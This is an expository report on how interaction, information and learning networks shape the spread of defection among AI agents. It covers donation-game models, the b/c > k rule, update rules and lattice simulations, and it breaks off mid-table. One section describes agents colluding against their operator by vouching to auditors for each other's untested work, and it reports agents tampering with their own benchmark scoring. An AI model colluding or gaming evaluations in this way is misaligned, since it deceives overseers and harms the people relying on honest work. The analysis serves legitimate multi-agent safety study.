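# How the network connecting AI agents affects the spread of defection

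## Defection, networks and the kinds of tie between agents

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and chooses its own actions, usually using a large language model. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents, some of which belong to other owners. In these dealings, one side can benefit from the other's good conduct and give nothing back, which game theorists call defection.

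Evolutionary biologists and game theorists have long studied how defection spreads through a population. Much of the answer depends on the network, meaning the pattern of who meets, copies and watches whom. Cooperators who would lose out if everyone met everyone can survive if they mostly meet one another. But the models behind that result nearly always assume that individuals copy whichever neighbours do well, and it is far from obvious that AI agents do.

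### The games

The simplest setting is the donation game. Each of two players may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Paying is cooperation. Keeping the money, while still pocketing whatever the partner gives, is defection against that partner. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
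| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

In either column, defecting (the bottom row) yields 1 more than cooperating, because the defector saves the cost. Two players who care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect, and each will get 0 instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating. Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. The donation game is the most convenient version because a single number, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c, summarizes the stakes.

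In a well-mixed population, any agent is equally likely to meet any other. If 50 of 101 agents cooperate, half of a defector's possible partners are cooperators, so it earns 1.5 per meeting on average. A cooperator cannot meet itself, so only 49 of its 100 possible partners cooperate. It earns 1.47 on average, minus the 1 it loses by cooperating, which leaves 0.47. The gap of 1.03 would be the same with 5 cooperators or 95. In a population of N, the gap is c + b/(N − 1), and the second term shrinks as the population grows.

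Before defection can spread, the model needs an update rule, the rule by which an agent changes its behaviour. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, describe a common one as a form of learning. A randomly picked agent chooses a "teacher" from the population, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and tries to imitate the teacher's behaviour. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, so agents choose them disproportionately often. For a very large population, the replicator equation, the standard description of such dynamics, gives the change in the share x of cooperators as x times the difference between what cooperators earn and what everyone earns on average. In the donation game this is −c·x(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture of the two types, so cooperation dies out and the average payoff, 2x with these numbers, falls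 from 2 to 0.

The public goods game is the same dilemma for a group. Each member decides whether to pay into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and all members share it equally whether they paid or not. If the factor is greater than one but smaller than the number of members, every contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off, so defection means free-riding on the others.

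The argument for defection depends heavily on the assumption that agents meet with equal chance. When cooperators meet each other, they earn 2 per meeting, while defectors who meet each other earn 0. If network ties make cooperators meet mostly each other, they can earn more than defectors, an effect called network reciprocity. The strength of this effect depends on the number of ties as well as the payoffs. The best-known condition is b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours each agent has.

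### The vocabulary of networks

A network consists of nodes, here the agents, and ties between them. A tie may run both ways, as a trade does, or only one way, as when one agent can read another's records. An agent's degree, k, is the number of ties it has, and a hub is an agent with far more ties than most.

Hubs raise a question of bookkeeping that matters later. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) writes the payoff of agent i in the donation game as

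f_i = −c·s_i + b·Σ_j p_ij·s_j,

where s is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and p_ij is the share of i's interactions that it has with j. A cooperator with four partners, three of which cooperate, earns 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. So does a cooperating hub with 40 partners, 30 of which cooperate. But this formula averages over partners. Other models add the games up, and then the small agent has 5 and the hub 50, which makes the hub look like an excellent example to follow although it does no better per deal.

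Clustering measures how often two neighbours of an agent are also tied to each other. Modularity measures how strongly the network divides into separate groups. It is the share of ties that lie inside groups, minus the share expected if each agent kept the same number of ties but formed them at random. For example, if two groups of five agents each have ties between all their members, and one tie joins the groups, then 20 of the 21 ties lie inside a group. About half would do so at random, so the modularity is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, which is high for such a small network.

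The last example, two groups joined by a bridge, is one of about ten network shapes that recur in this literature. The complete graph, in which every agent has a tie to every other, is the well-mixed population drawn as a network. In a ring, each agent has one neighbour on either side. A lattice extends this pattern to two dimensions, like a chessboard on which each square touches four or eight others. On both, a behaviour that spreads from neighbour to neighbour has to travel the whole distance step by step.

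In a random network, ties connect pairs of agents regardless of where they are. Almost any agent can reach almost any other in a few steps, but neighbours of the same agent are rarely tied to each other. A small-world network has both short paths and closely connected neighbourhoods. It can be built from a ring in which each agent is tied to the nearest two on each side. The ring's clustering is exactly one half, meaning that half of the possible ties between an agent's neighbours exist. Moving a small number of ties to random places leaves the neighbourhoods mostly intact and creates shortcuts that shorten paths across the whole network.

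In a scale-free network, the number of agents with k ties falls off as a power of k, slowly enough that a few agents, the hubs, have very many ties. For *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) built such networks with 10,000 agents. About half of the agents had four or five ties and the top 2.5 per cent had between 36 and 100, so the average of 8.64 describes neither group well.

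The extreme case of a hub is the star, where one agent has a tie to all the others and they have none among themselves. Its average degree is 2(N − 1)/N, just under 2. A ring has an average degree of 2, but the two networks behave very differently. Stars, chains and trees are all common in engineered systems. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. In a tree, an agent delegates to several others, which may delegate in turn. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of an orchestrator agent, sold by the software company ServiceNow, that coordinates specialised agents across a firm's departments.

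### Three networks over the same agents

It is tempting to speak of "the" network that connects a set of agents. There are at least three, and they need not coincide.

Suppose five manufacturers each let an agent trade components with other firms. An agent can have a batch tested before passing it on, at a cost of 1, which saves the receiving firm 3 in losses from faulty parts. An agent defects against its trading partner if it skips the test while accepting tested parts from others. Agent A trades with B and C, and can also read D's delivery record on a shared platform. Once a month, A's owner looks up how much E has earned and, if E did better, gives A the same instructions as E.

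A's ties to B and C belong to the interaction network, which describes who acts on whom and so affects whose payoff. A's tie to D belongs to the information network, which describes whose actions or messages an agent can see. A's tie to E belongs to the learning network, which determines whose behaviour an agent may adopt.

Suppose next that E stops testing and its partners are slow to notice. E's profits go up, A's owner copies E's settings, and B and C start to receive untested parts. Neither has ever traded with E, and a map of trades may show no path from E to either of them. If D's record shows skipped tests, by contrast, the effect depends on how A makes its choices. A conditional cooperator, which cooperates more when those around it do, would cut back on its own tests, while an agent looking for reliable suppliers would just avoid D. Real purchasing agents may well have many ties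 like A's to D. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, expect buying agents to respond to other agents' reviews and persuasion as well as to the goods' features.

In the example the owner does the copying, and this is probably the best case for applying the classical models to AI at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, counts the choices of developers and users among the selection pressures on agents, because people replace agents that perform badly with ones that perform well. A population of agents can therefore change as if its members imitated each other, even if none of them do. Hammond and colleagues also expect a small number of underlying models to power many agents. A developer that updates such a model changes all of those agents at once, and so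 acts as a hub in the learning network even where the agents never trade with each other.

Classical theory has mostly used one network for both interaction and learning, as *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) noted. Nowak and colleagues make the same simplification but point out that it is optional. Separating the two networks can change the results. *Effect of expanding learning scope on the evolution of cooperation* (2022) reports simulations on scale-free networks in which the distance over which agents played and the distance over which they copied could vary separately. When agents played with others further away, cooperation fell. When they kept playing locally but copied from further away, the result depended on the conditions. Where conditions were hard for cooperation, copying from up to five steps away, which on these networks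 is nearly the whole population, raised it to 16.8 per cent. Where conditions were easier, copying from up to two steps away cut cooperation sharply, to 28.8 per cent, and extending the range to five steps brought it back up to 58.8 per cent. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* found a similar dip, followed by a recovery or at least a halt in the decline, in some versions of the public goods game. In those versions, cooperation did not spread at all once agents played beyond their immediate neighbours. Adding ties therefore has no fixed effect on defection, even in simulations where everyone copies success, and predicting the effect requires knowing which ties were added.

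The distinction also clears up a confusion between fields. AI engineers usually use "communication topology" to mean the information network, which determines whose messages each agent receives. The classical results on cooperation concern the interaction and learning networks, so two papers can both study a ring and have almost nothing in common. In Ilami and Heydari (2026), *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, for instance, ten language-model agents all play the same game with the same partners throughout, and the experimenters vary only who can see whose past moves. In the experiments of Passaro and colleagues, a tie means that two agents may play together, and agents base their later choices on their memory of those games, so the tie affects both whom an agent plays and what information it has.

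Ilami and Heydari argue that an operator often can't change the interaction network, because it can't choose the counterparties in a market, for example, but may still be able to decide what each agent sees. How much anyone can decide depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Only in the first kind could someone change all three networks at will.

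### Defection against whom

In the trading example, defection harmed the partner, but it can harm someone else instead. Suppose two agents exchange favours. With each favour the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, as in the table above, but their operator also loses 5. For example, each agent might vouch to auditors for the other's untested batches. If each does one favour, the agents are cooperating with each other and each gains 2 overall, while the operator loses 10. Both are defecting against the operator, because it paid for honest work and did not get it.

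Defection is therefore always against somebody, and a claim that a network "promotes cooperation" is incomplete unless it specifies the parties. A tight cluster that protects honest traders from cheats would, in the same way, protect a price-fixing ring from a member tempted to undercut it.

Hammond and colleagues classify a failure as conflict when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some and worse for none, as in mutual defection in the donation game. They classify it as collusion when AI systems cooperate in a way that nobody else wants. One of their examples is the German petrol market, where the evidence strongly suggests that pricing algorithms adapted to one another in a way that raised prices for drivers. In a more recent case, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own benchmark. Some social dilemmas harm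 people who are not obviously players. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and leave its user to cancel all but one later, which would harm the restaurants and everyone else who wanted to eat out.

### The question for deployed agents

Hammond and colleagues list network effects among seven risk factors for systems of many agents. They expect networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI agents take over positions that people used to hold. They add that agents may change the pattern of connections themselves, for instance by preferring to deal with other AI systems. They call for research into which kinds of network are most vulnerable to malicious agents. They also recommend using evolutionary game theory, which produced the classical results, but note that researchers still have to establish which of its concepts apply to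 AI agents and which need adapting.

Passaro and colleagues put the matter more bluntly in October 2026: "Assessing the safety of multi-agent AI requires mapping who interacts with whom." Their own evidence concerns conventions, such as which of two words a population settles on, where both players gain by agreeing and neither can profit by exploiting the other. This is a good reason to map the interactions, but it doesn't establish whether defection would spread along the same ties, because an agent that defects benefits when its neighbours don't do the same.

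## Mathematical models of cooperation on fixed networks

Evolutionary graph theory describes mathematically how a behaviour spreads when individuals interact only with their neighbours on a network. It comes from biology and is written in terms of births and deaths, but the same equations apply when agents imitate successful neighbours. The theory gives exact conditions under which a network protects cooperators from defectors. Because each step of the argument is explicit, readers can also see where that protection depends on agents copying success.

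### The model

N agents occupy the nodes of a fixed network. Each agent plays the donation game with all of its neighbours, and either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. Its payoff determines its fitness, meaning how likely other agents are to copy its behaviour. One agent then changes its behaviour according to the update rule, and the cycle repeats. If agents never try out a behaviour at random, this can only end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting.

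The usual measure of a behaviour's success is its fixation probability, the chance that a single agent with that behaviour, placed at random among N − 1 agents with the old one, eventually converts them all. If payoffs made no difference, this chance would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation when the fixation probability is above 1/N for a lone cooperator and below 1/N for a lone defector.

Nearly all the results assume weak selection. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero, so payoffs have only a small effect on a process that is otherwise random. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, justify this assumption by noting that the game is only one of many things that contribute to an individual's success. The same may be true for a purchasing agent whose owner also cares about speed and running costs.

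Even when selection favours cooperation in this sense, the advantage can be small. Suppose 100 agents are arranged in a ring, with b = 3 and c = 1, and each agent's fitness is 1 plus a hundredth of its average payoff per partner. A formula in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a lone cooperator a 1.23 per cent chance of taking over and a lone defector a 0.77 per cent chance. If payoffs did not affect fitness, each would have a 1 per cent chance.

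### Update rules

Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. In terms of learning, an agent drops its old behaviour and adopts a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy a successful neighbour. Under imitation updating, the agent also considers its own payoff and may keep its current behaviour. Under birth-death updating, an agent is first chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with fitter agents more likely to be chosen, and its copy then replaces a random neighbour.

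In a well-mixed population these rules lead to almost the same result. On a network they don't, and a ring makes it easy to see why. Suppose a block of cooperators borders on a block of defectors, again with b = 3 and c = 1. The four agents nearest the border earn the following in total:

| | Second-last cooperator | Last cooperator | First defector | Second defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating neighbours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
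| Payoff | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the border moves only when one of the two agents beside it dies. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator (payoff 1) competes with the second defector (payoff 0) for the empty place. If the last cooperator dies, the second-last cooperator (payoff 4) competes with the first defector (payoff 3). The cooperator has the higher payoff in both cases, so the border tends to move into the defectors' block. On a long ring, cooperators have the advantage overall whenever b/c > 2.

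Under birth-death updating, the border moves when the last cooperator's copy replaces the first defector, or when the first defector's copy replaces the last cooperator. The last cooperator earns b − 2c = 1 and the first defector earns b = 3, so the defectors advance. A larger benefit doesn't help, because it raises both payoffs equally. The cooperator further inside earns 4, but its copies only replace other cooperators. Under imitation updating, the first defector's own payoff of 3 makes it more likely to remain a defector, and cooperators gain ground only if b/c > 4.

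### The condition b/c > k

Ohtsuki and colleagues extended the argument to networks in which every agent has k neighbours. Consider death-birth updating, with a cooperator and a defector next to the same vacancy. Whatever they receive from the vacant place is the same for both, so it cancels out, and each has k − 1 other neighbours. Write q(C|C) for the chance that a neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q(C|D) for the chance that a neighbour of a defector does. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, so the expected payoffs are

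cooperator: b(k − 1)·q(C|C) − ck

defector: b(k − 1)·q(C|D)

The outcome now depends on how much more often cooperators have cooperating neighbours than defectors do. Copying creates this difference because an agent that has just copied a neighbour behaves as that neighbour does. To find the size of the difference, Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, a method that tracks how often each combination of types occurs in neighbouring pairs and estimates all larger patterns from these frequencies. Under weak selection, the difference settles at q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1) long before the overall share of cooperators has changed much.

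Multiplying this by the k − 1 neighbours gives exactly one, so a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, whether k is 3 or 30. The cooperator's net advantage is therefore b − ck, which is positive if b/c > k. Extra ties make cooperation harder because each one raises the total cost of helping, while the cooperator still has only one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. Ohtsuki and colleagues write that "the fewer friends I have the more strongly my fate is bound to theirs," and compare the rule with Hamilton's rule in biology, in which altruism towards kin is worthwhile if b/c > 1/r, where r is relatedness.

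Under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the competing cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and only the cooperator loses payoff by helping, so no b/c ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. For imitation updating, the condition is b/c > k + 2.

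Pair approximation is exact only for infinite networks without loops, so Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule by simulation, with a million runs per setting and populations of 100 and 500. With k as the average degree, the rule held well for rings, lattices and random networks, and slightly less well for scale-free networks. Allen and Nowak later proved the results by exact methods for networks that look the same from every node (*Games on graphs*, 2014).

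Their proof also shows that, under each update rule, selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than the agents it competes with. Under death-birth updating, these are its neighbours' neighbours, which are its rivals for a vacancy. Under birth-death updating, they are its own neighbours, which it is helping. The order of birth and death does not matter. If a random agent reproduces and its copy is more likely to replace a neighbour with a low payoff, the condition is the same as for death-birth updating.

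Allen and Nowak also cover pairwise comparison, in which an agent compares itself with one random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour the better it has done relative to the agent. This is close to how A's owner copies E in the trading example. Under pairwise comparison, selection never favours cooperation in the donation game on these networks, however large the benefit. An owner who discards an agent's settings and chooses new ones from several neighbours based on their results is closer to death-birth updating, so the condition b/c > k applies.

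Knowing that agents copy success isn't enough to predict whether a network will protect cooperators, and people who run agents probably don't all follow the same rule. Theorists have begun to study mixtures of rules. In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse populations in which each step follows the death-birth rule with a fixed probability and the birth-death rule otherwise.

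### Small populations and dense networks

The condition b/c > k holds for populations much larger than k. For a population of N, the exact condition under death-birth updating is

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, this is 98/(25 − 2), or about 4.3. The correction is small here but grows quickly with the number of ties. Under imitation updating, the corresponding threshold is (N(k + 2) − 2k − 2)/(N − 2k − 2). For 100 agents, the two formulas give these minimum ratios:

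| Neighbours per agent | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| 40 | 196 | 229 |
| 99 | none | none |

The last row is the complete graph, where N/k is 100/99. This makes the denominator negative, and the death-birth formula gives −99, so no positive ratio favours cooperation. A negative threshold means selection can instead favour spite, which is giving up some of one's own payoff to harm a neighbour, because in a dense network most of the agents one could harm are also competitors. The denominator reaches zero at k = N/2, so selection cannot favour cooperation once each agent interacts with half of the population.

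In a small team of ten agents, the threshold is 2.7 on a ring, where each agent has two partners. It rises to 16 when each agent has four partners, and no threshold exists when each has five.

### Networks of any shape

In real networks, some agents have many more ties than others. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a formula for death-birth updating that covers such networks too. The derivation traces each agent's behaviour back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's neighbour, and so on, so the line of descent is a random walk across the network. Two agents behave alike once their lines have met at a common source. The expected time until two such walks meet equals the expected time the two agents spend behaving differently.

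Let tₙ be this time, averaged over pairs of agents at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Let T be the total time until one behaviour has taken over. Two agents n steps apart then behave alike for a time of T − tₙ. Over the whole process, a cooperator pays c for all of T and receives b from its neighbours for T − t₁. Its rivals are two steps away. A rival pays c for T − t₂ and receives b from its own neighbours, three steps from the cooperator, for T − t₃. The cooperator comes out ahead if

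−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

T cancels, and the condition becomes

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁), provided that t₃ is greater than t₁.

The numerator measures how long the cooperator bears a cost that its rival does not. The denominator measures how much longer the cooperator has cooperating neighbours than its rival does. On the ring of 100 agents, t₁ is 99, t₂ is 98 and t₃ is 147, so the threshold is 98/48, or about 2.04, as in the table. For an irregular network, a computer finds the times by solving one linear equation for each pair of agents, or 4,950 equations for 100 agents.

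On a star, every step of a walk goes from the hub to an outer agent or back, so walks of one step and three steps both connect the hub with an outer agent. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, so no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favor cooperation. An orchestrator and agents that interact only with it form a star. Adding a tie between the hubs of two stars lowers the threshold to 2.5 when there are many outer agents, and to about 2.7 when each hub has ten.

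The relative strength of an agent's ties can matter as much as their number. Cooperation among agents with five equally strong ties needs a ratio above 5. If each agent instead does ten times as much business with one partner as with each of the other four, the threshold drops to 1.9, because much of an agent's help goes to a partner that mainly helps it in return. Leaving out the strength of ties can therefore change the prediction for a network drawn from records of contacts. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* applies the formula to data on zebras and wild asses. Both networks behaved like well-mixed populations when every observed association counted as a tie, but could support cooperation when the links reflected how close the animals were.

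Modular networks do not automatically protect cooperators either. Suppose 100 agents form groups of equal size, with equally strong ties between all members of a group and very weak ties to everyone else. The threshold is about 3.1 with 25 groups of four, 10.8 with ten groups of ten, and 2,401 with two groups of fifty. Each group of fifty is a well-mixed population, so separating it from the other group does little to protect the cooperators inside.

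The same formula gave thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71 per cent of them, a high enough ratio would favour cooperation, and the threshold was always higher than the average degree. But thresholds varied a lot among networks with the same average degree, and they can differ even between two networks with identical lists of degrees.

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that the threshold also doesn't fully capture how well one network supports cooperation compared with another. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over the network exceeds 1/N above the threshold, but from there it may rise steeply on one network and slowly on another.

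In networks with hubs, results can depend on whether a model adds up each player's payoffs or averages them. The choice doesn't affect the thresholds if everyone has the same number of ties. Where the number of ties differs, averaging can remove the entire advantage that unequal networks otherwise give cooperators, as Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) showed in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*. Anyone applying these models to AI agents would therefore need to know whether owners judge an agent by its total profit or by its profit per deal.

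### Separate networks for playing and copying

So far, agents have copied the same neighbours they play with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each agent h partners in the interaction network and g role models in the learning network, with l agents that are both. For death-birth updating in a large population, selection favours cooperation if

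b/c > hg/l.

If all three numbers are 4, the networks coincide and the threshold is 4, as before. If each agent still has four partners and four role models, but only two neighbours are both, the threshold doubles to 8. It rises to 16 if only one neighbour is both, and if none are, cooperation never has the advantage.

Agents that copy one another come to behave alike, but interaction partners with no learning tie between them are no more alike than two random members of the population. A cooperator therefore gains from being copied only if its imitators are also its partners, because only then do they cooperate with it. Allen and Nowak express this as the probability that a random step along the learning network, followed by one along the interaction network, returns to the starting point. If each agent has four neighbours in each network and two of them are shared, the first step leads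 to a shared neighbour half of the time, and the second step returns from there a quarter of the time. The probability is one in eight, so b/c must exceed 8 for cooperation to be favoured.

In the trading example, A trades with B and C but copies E, so its overlap is zero. If all agents were in A's position, no shape of trading network would protect honest testers. This may well be the normal case for AI agents whose owners copy competitors, because two suppliers of the same part have reason to study each other's results but little reason to trade.

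Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco checked the formula in simulated populations of 100 and 500. For each combination of h, g and l, they generated 3,000 pairs of networks and ran 5,000 simulations on each pair. The results agreed with the formula apart from a small shift that shrank as the population grew. They also confirmed that h and g are interchangeable, so for a given overlap, having many partners and few role models hinders cooperation as much as having few partners and many role models.

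This result appears to conflict with the simulations described earlier, in which copying from further away sometimes raised cooperation. However, those simulations used scale-free networks, while the formula assumes weak selection and the same number of ties for every agent. The result also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, where two cooperators share a job and each would rather do it alone than leave it undone, selection can favour cooperation even with no overlap.

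### One-way ties

Many interactions between agents are one-way, as when one agent supplies data to another and gets nothing back. This seems to rule out network reciprocity, because a cooperator whose behaviour spreads along such a tie cannot receive help in return.

Su and Plotkin (2021) proved in *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions* that cooperation can succeed even when help between two agents goes only one way. In their basic model, every agent can help k/2 others and receive help from a different k/2. If receivers copy givers, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k − 1. If givers copy receivers, the condition is b/c > k(k − 1)/(k − 2). With three ties in each direction (k = 6), the thresholds are 5 and 7.5.

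Copying still produces clusters of cooperators, even though no two agents can repay each other. When receivers copy givers, a cooperator has on average k/(2(k − 1)) more cooperators among its suppliers than a defector has, which is 0.6 for k = 6. It bears the cost c of giving to each of its three receivers, so it does better than a defector if 0.6b > 3c, or b > 5c.

Su and Plotkin also studied networks that mix one-way and two-way ties. If a share p of the ties is one-way, the threshold in a large network with many ties per agent is k(2 − p)²/(4 − 3p). This equals k when all ties are two-way or all are one-way, but it falls to 0.89k when two-thirds are one-way. They conclude that some one-way ties help cooperation.

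That conclusion depends on what is held constant, because making a two-way tie one-way also removes an act of help and its cost. For a given amount of help, mutual ties still protect cooperators better. An agent that helps three others and receives help from three has a threshold of 3 if they are the same three partners, but 5 or more if its customers and suppliers are different agents.

The proofs require that behaviour can spread from any agent to any other. A chain in which agents copy only their supplier does not meet this requirement. The first agent has nobody to copy, so it never changes, and its behaviour eventually spreads to all the others regardless of what they earn.

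### Bots among imitating agents

All of these models assume that everyone follows the same update rule. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) adds bots whose policy is fixed. The other agents, called normal individuals, play with their neighbours and copy one another by death-birth updating. The bots occupy random places in the network and affect their neighbours' payoffs, but in the basic model nobody copies them.

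Reciprocating bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Neutral bots do nothing, and a neighbour neither gains nor loses by having one. Let p be the share of bots. In the donation game, selection favours cooperation among the normal individuals when p exceeds the following thresholds:

reciprocating bots: ((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

neutral bots: ((c/b)k − 1)/((c/b)(k − 1))

With four neighbours (k = 4) and b/c = 2, cooperation would lose without bots because b/c is less than k. Since (c/b)k = 2, the first formula gives 1/3, so one in three agents must be a reciprocating bot. The second formula gives 1/(0.5 × 3), or 2/3.

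These numbers come from the same calculation as b/c > k. A cooperator gives up c for each of its four neighbours, a total of 4 if c is 1. Clustering gives it one extra cooperating neighbour, which adds 2. If a third of its other three neighbours are reciprocating bots, it has one bot neighbour on average, which gives another 2 to a cooperator and nothing to a defector. The cooperator then breaks even, and with more bots it has a net gain.

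Neutral bots promote cooperation by reducing the number of normal neighbours each agent has. The condition for cooperation can be written as b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p), where the right-hand side is the average number of normal neighbours of a competitor for a vacancy. With k = 4, a bot share of two-thirds (p = 2/3) reduces this number from 4 to 2. Cooperators gain because they no longer help neighbours that would give nothing back.

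The general version of the formula also covers a committed minority of defectors, although Fu and colleagues concentrate on helpful bots. A cooperator loses c to a bot that always defects, and a defector gets nothing from it. With these values, the terms containing p cancel and the threshold is b/c > k again, however many bots there are. The same happens with bots that cooperate with everyone. In this model, then, agents that always defect reduce what everyone earns but do not turn the others into defectors. This result would not hold if other agents imitated them or reacted to their behaviour.

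The long-run share of cooperators peaks when the number of reciprocating bots is somewhere between the threshold and a network full of bots. Cooperation spreads when an agent can choose between neighbours with different payoffs. As bots fill the network, more and more agents have only one normal neighbour left to copy, and they copy it regardless of its payoff. Payoffs then lose their influence, and the share of cooperators drifts back towards one half, the level expected from chance alone.

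Fu and colleagues simulated this on a random network of 800 nodes with four neighbours each and b/c = 3.5, and averaged 40 runs of four billion steps each. Cooperation peaked when bots made up 40 to 50 per cent of the network. With these settings, their formula gives a long-run cooperator share of about 42 per cent without bots. The share peaks at about 78 per cent with reciprocating bots but only 56 per cent with neutral ones, so most of the benefit comes from the bots' behaviour rather than the thinning.

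The formula and the simulations diverged once more than half of the nodes were bots, because the method assumes a large population of normal individuals. The two-thirds threshold for neutral bots lies in this range, so it is best treated as a rough guide. When two-thirds of the nodes are bots, about one in five normal individuals has only bots as neighbours.

In further simulations, Fu and colleagues used language models as the bots and instructed them to be generous, harsh or unfailingly cooperative. They again found a threshold and an optimum, which depended on how strictly the bots policed their neighbours. These runs suggest that language models can carry out such a policy. But the individuals the models steered were still simulated imitators, so the runs do not show how a population of language models would respond to it.

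### What the assumptions exclude

Weak selection is the easiest assumption to test. Simulations with 100 agents matched the general formula when cooperation reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5 per cent, a level biologists have measured in yeast. An owner who selects agents on profit alone, in a business where one kind of deal makes most of the profit, may be applying much stronger selection. No efficient method can calculate the result for every network and every strength of selection unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Researchers therefore rely on simulations when selection is not weak, many of them on lattices and scale-free networks.

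Most of the formulas also leave out random changes of behaviour. Allen and Nowak showed how to include them. In every family of networks for which this has been calculated, more randomness raises the ratio that cooperation needs, because it breaks up clusters of cooperators. Language models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so this could be a serious omission. The formulas also assume that the stakes stay the same, although *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the random-walk method to games that change over time.

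The rule b/c > k depends most on the assumption that agents copy one another. In its derivation, cooperators had an advantage because they had one more cooperating neighbour than defectors did, and only copying produced that difference. Suppose instead that each agent follows its own instructions, which its owner gave without regard to the network. Cooperators and defectors then have the same share of cooperating neighbours, and a cooperator's payoff is ck lower than a defector's on every network. Having fewer ties only reduces the loss. However, defection can't spread by imitation in such a population, so any effect of the network on how much these agents cooperate must come about in another way, such as through what they see and how they react to it.

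Agents in these models have no memory and treat all their neighbours alike, so a cooperator keeps helping a neighbour that has never helped it, until the cooperator happens to copy a defector. Ohtsuki and colleagues saw this simplicity as a strength because it proves that cooperation can survive without reputation or clever strategies, and they proposed testing the rule on people in a laboratory. But people and language models can remember who defected against them, defect in return, or look for other partners.

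## Computer simulations of defectors spreading on networks

Simulations can drop the assumption of weak selection. For example, each agent can copy the best performer it can see, so that payoffs alone decide which strategy it adopts. The outcomes are more extreme than the formulas suggest. They also depend more on the details of the program, and much of the literature is a debate over which details matter.

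### One defector on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May started this line of work in 1992 with *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*. Their agents sit on a square lattice, and each plays with the eight agents around it. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector earns T, the "temptation", from a cooperator, where T is above 1. (Nowak and May wrote b for this number, but in this report b stands for the benefit of a cooperative act.) Cooperators and defectors both earn 0 against a defector, so this is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, slightly more favourable to cooperators than the donation game.

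After each round, every agent compares its total score with its neighbours' scores and adopts the behaviour of whichever agent scored highest. All agents do this at the same time, and none remembers earlier rounds. In the original version, each agent also plays one game against itself, so a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. May's *Necessity and Chance* calls this self-play reasonable if a player is really an organised group holding a territory.

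If one agent then becomes a defector, it earns 8T from its eight neighbours and nothing from itself. Each neighbour has lost a cooperating partner and scores 8, but it also sees cooperators one step further out that still score 9. It copies the defector only if 8T is more than 9, so up to T = 1.125 the defector stays alone. Above that, all eight neighbours switch at once and form a three-by-three block of defectors with the first one.

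The members of this block earn much less than its founder did. The defector in the middle now has only defectors around it and earns 0. The four in the middle of each side touch three cooperators and earn 3T, and the four at the corners touch five and earn 5T. The cooperators next to the block score 6, 7 or 8, depending on how many defectors they touch, and those in the next row score 9. The fate of the block depends on how the 5T of the corners compares with these scores:

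| Temptation | Comparison | What happens to the defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.125 | 8T is below 9 | The first defector stays alone |
| 1.125 to 1.4 | 5T is below 7 | The block shrinks to one defector, which grows into a block again |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 5T is between 7 and 8 | The block shrinks to a cross of five, then to one defector, and starts again |
| 1.6 to 1.8 | 5T is between 8 and 9 | The block stays as it is |
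| Above 1.8 | 5T is above 9 | The block grows to five by five and goes on growing at its corners |

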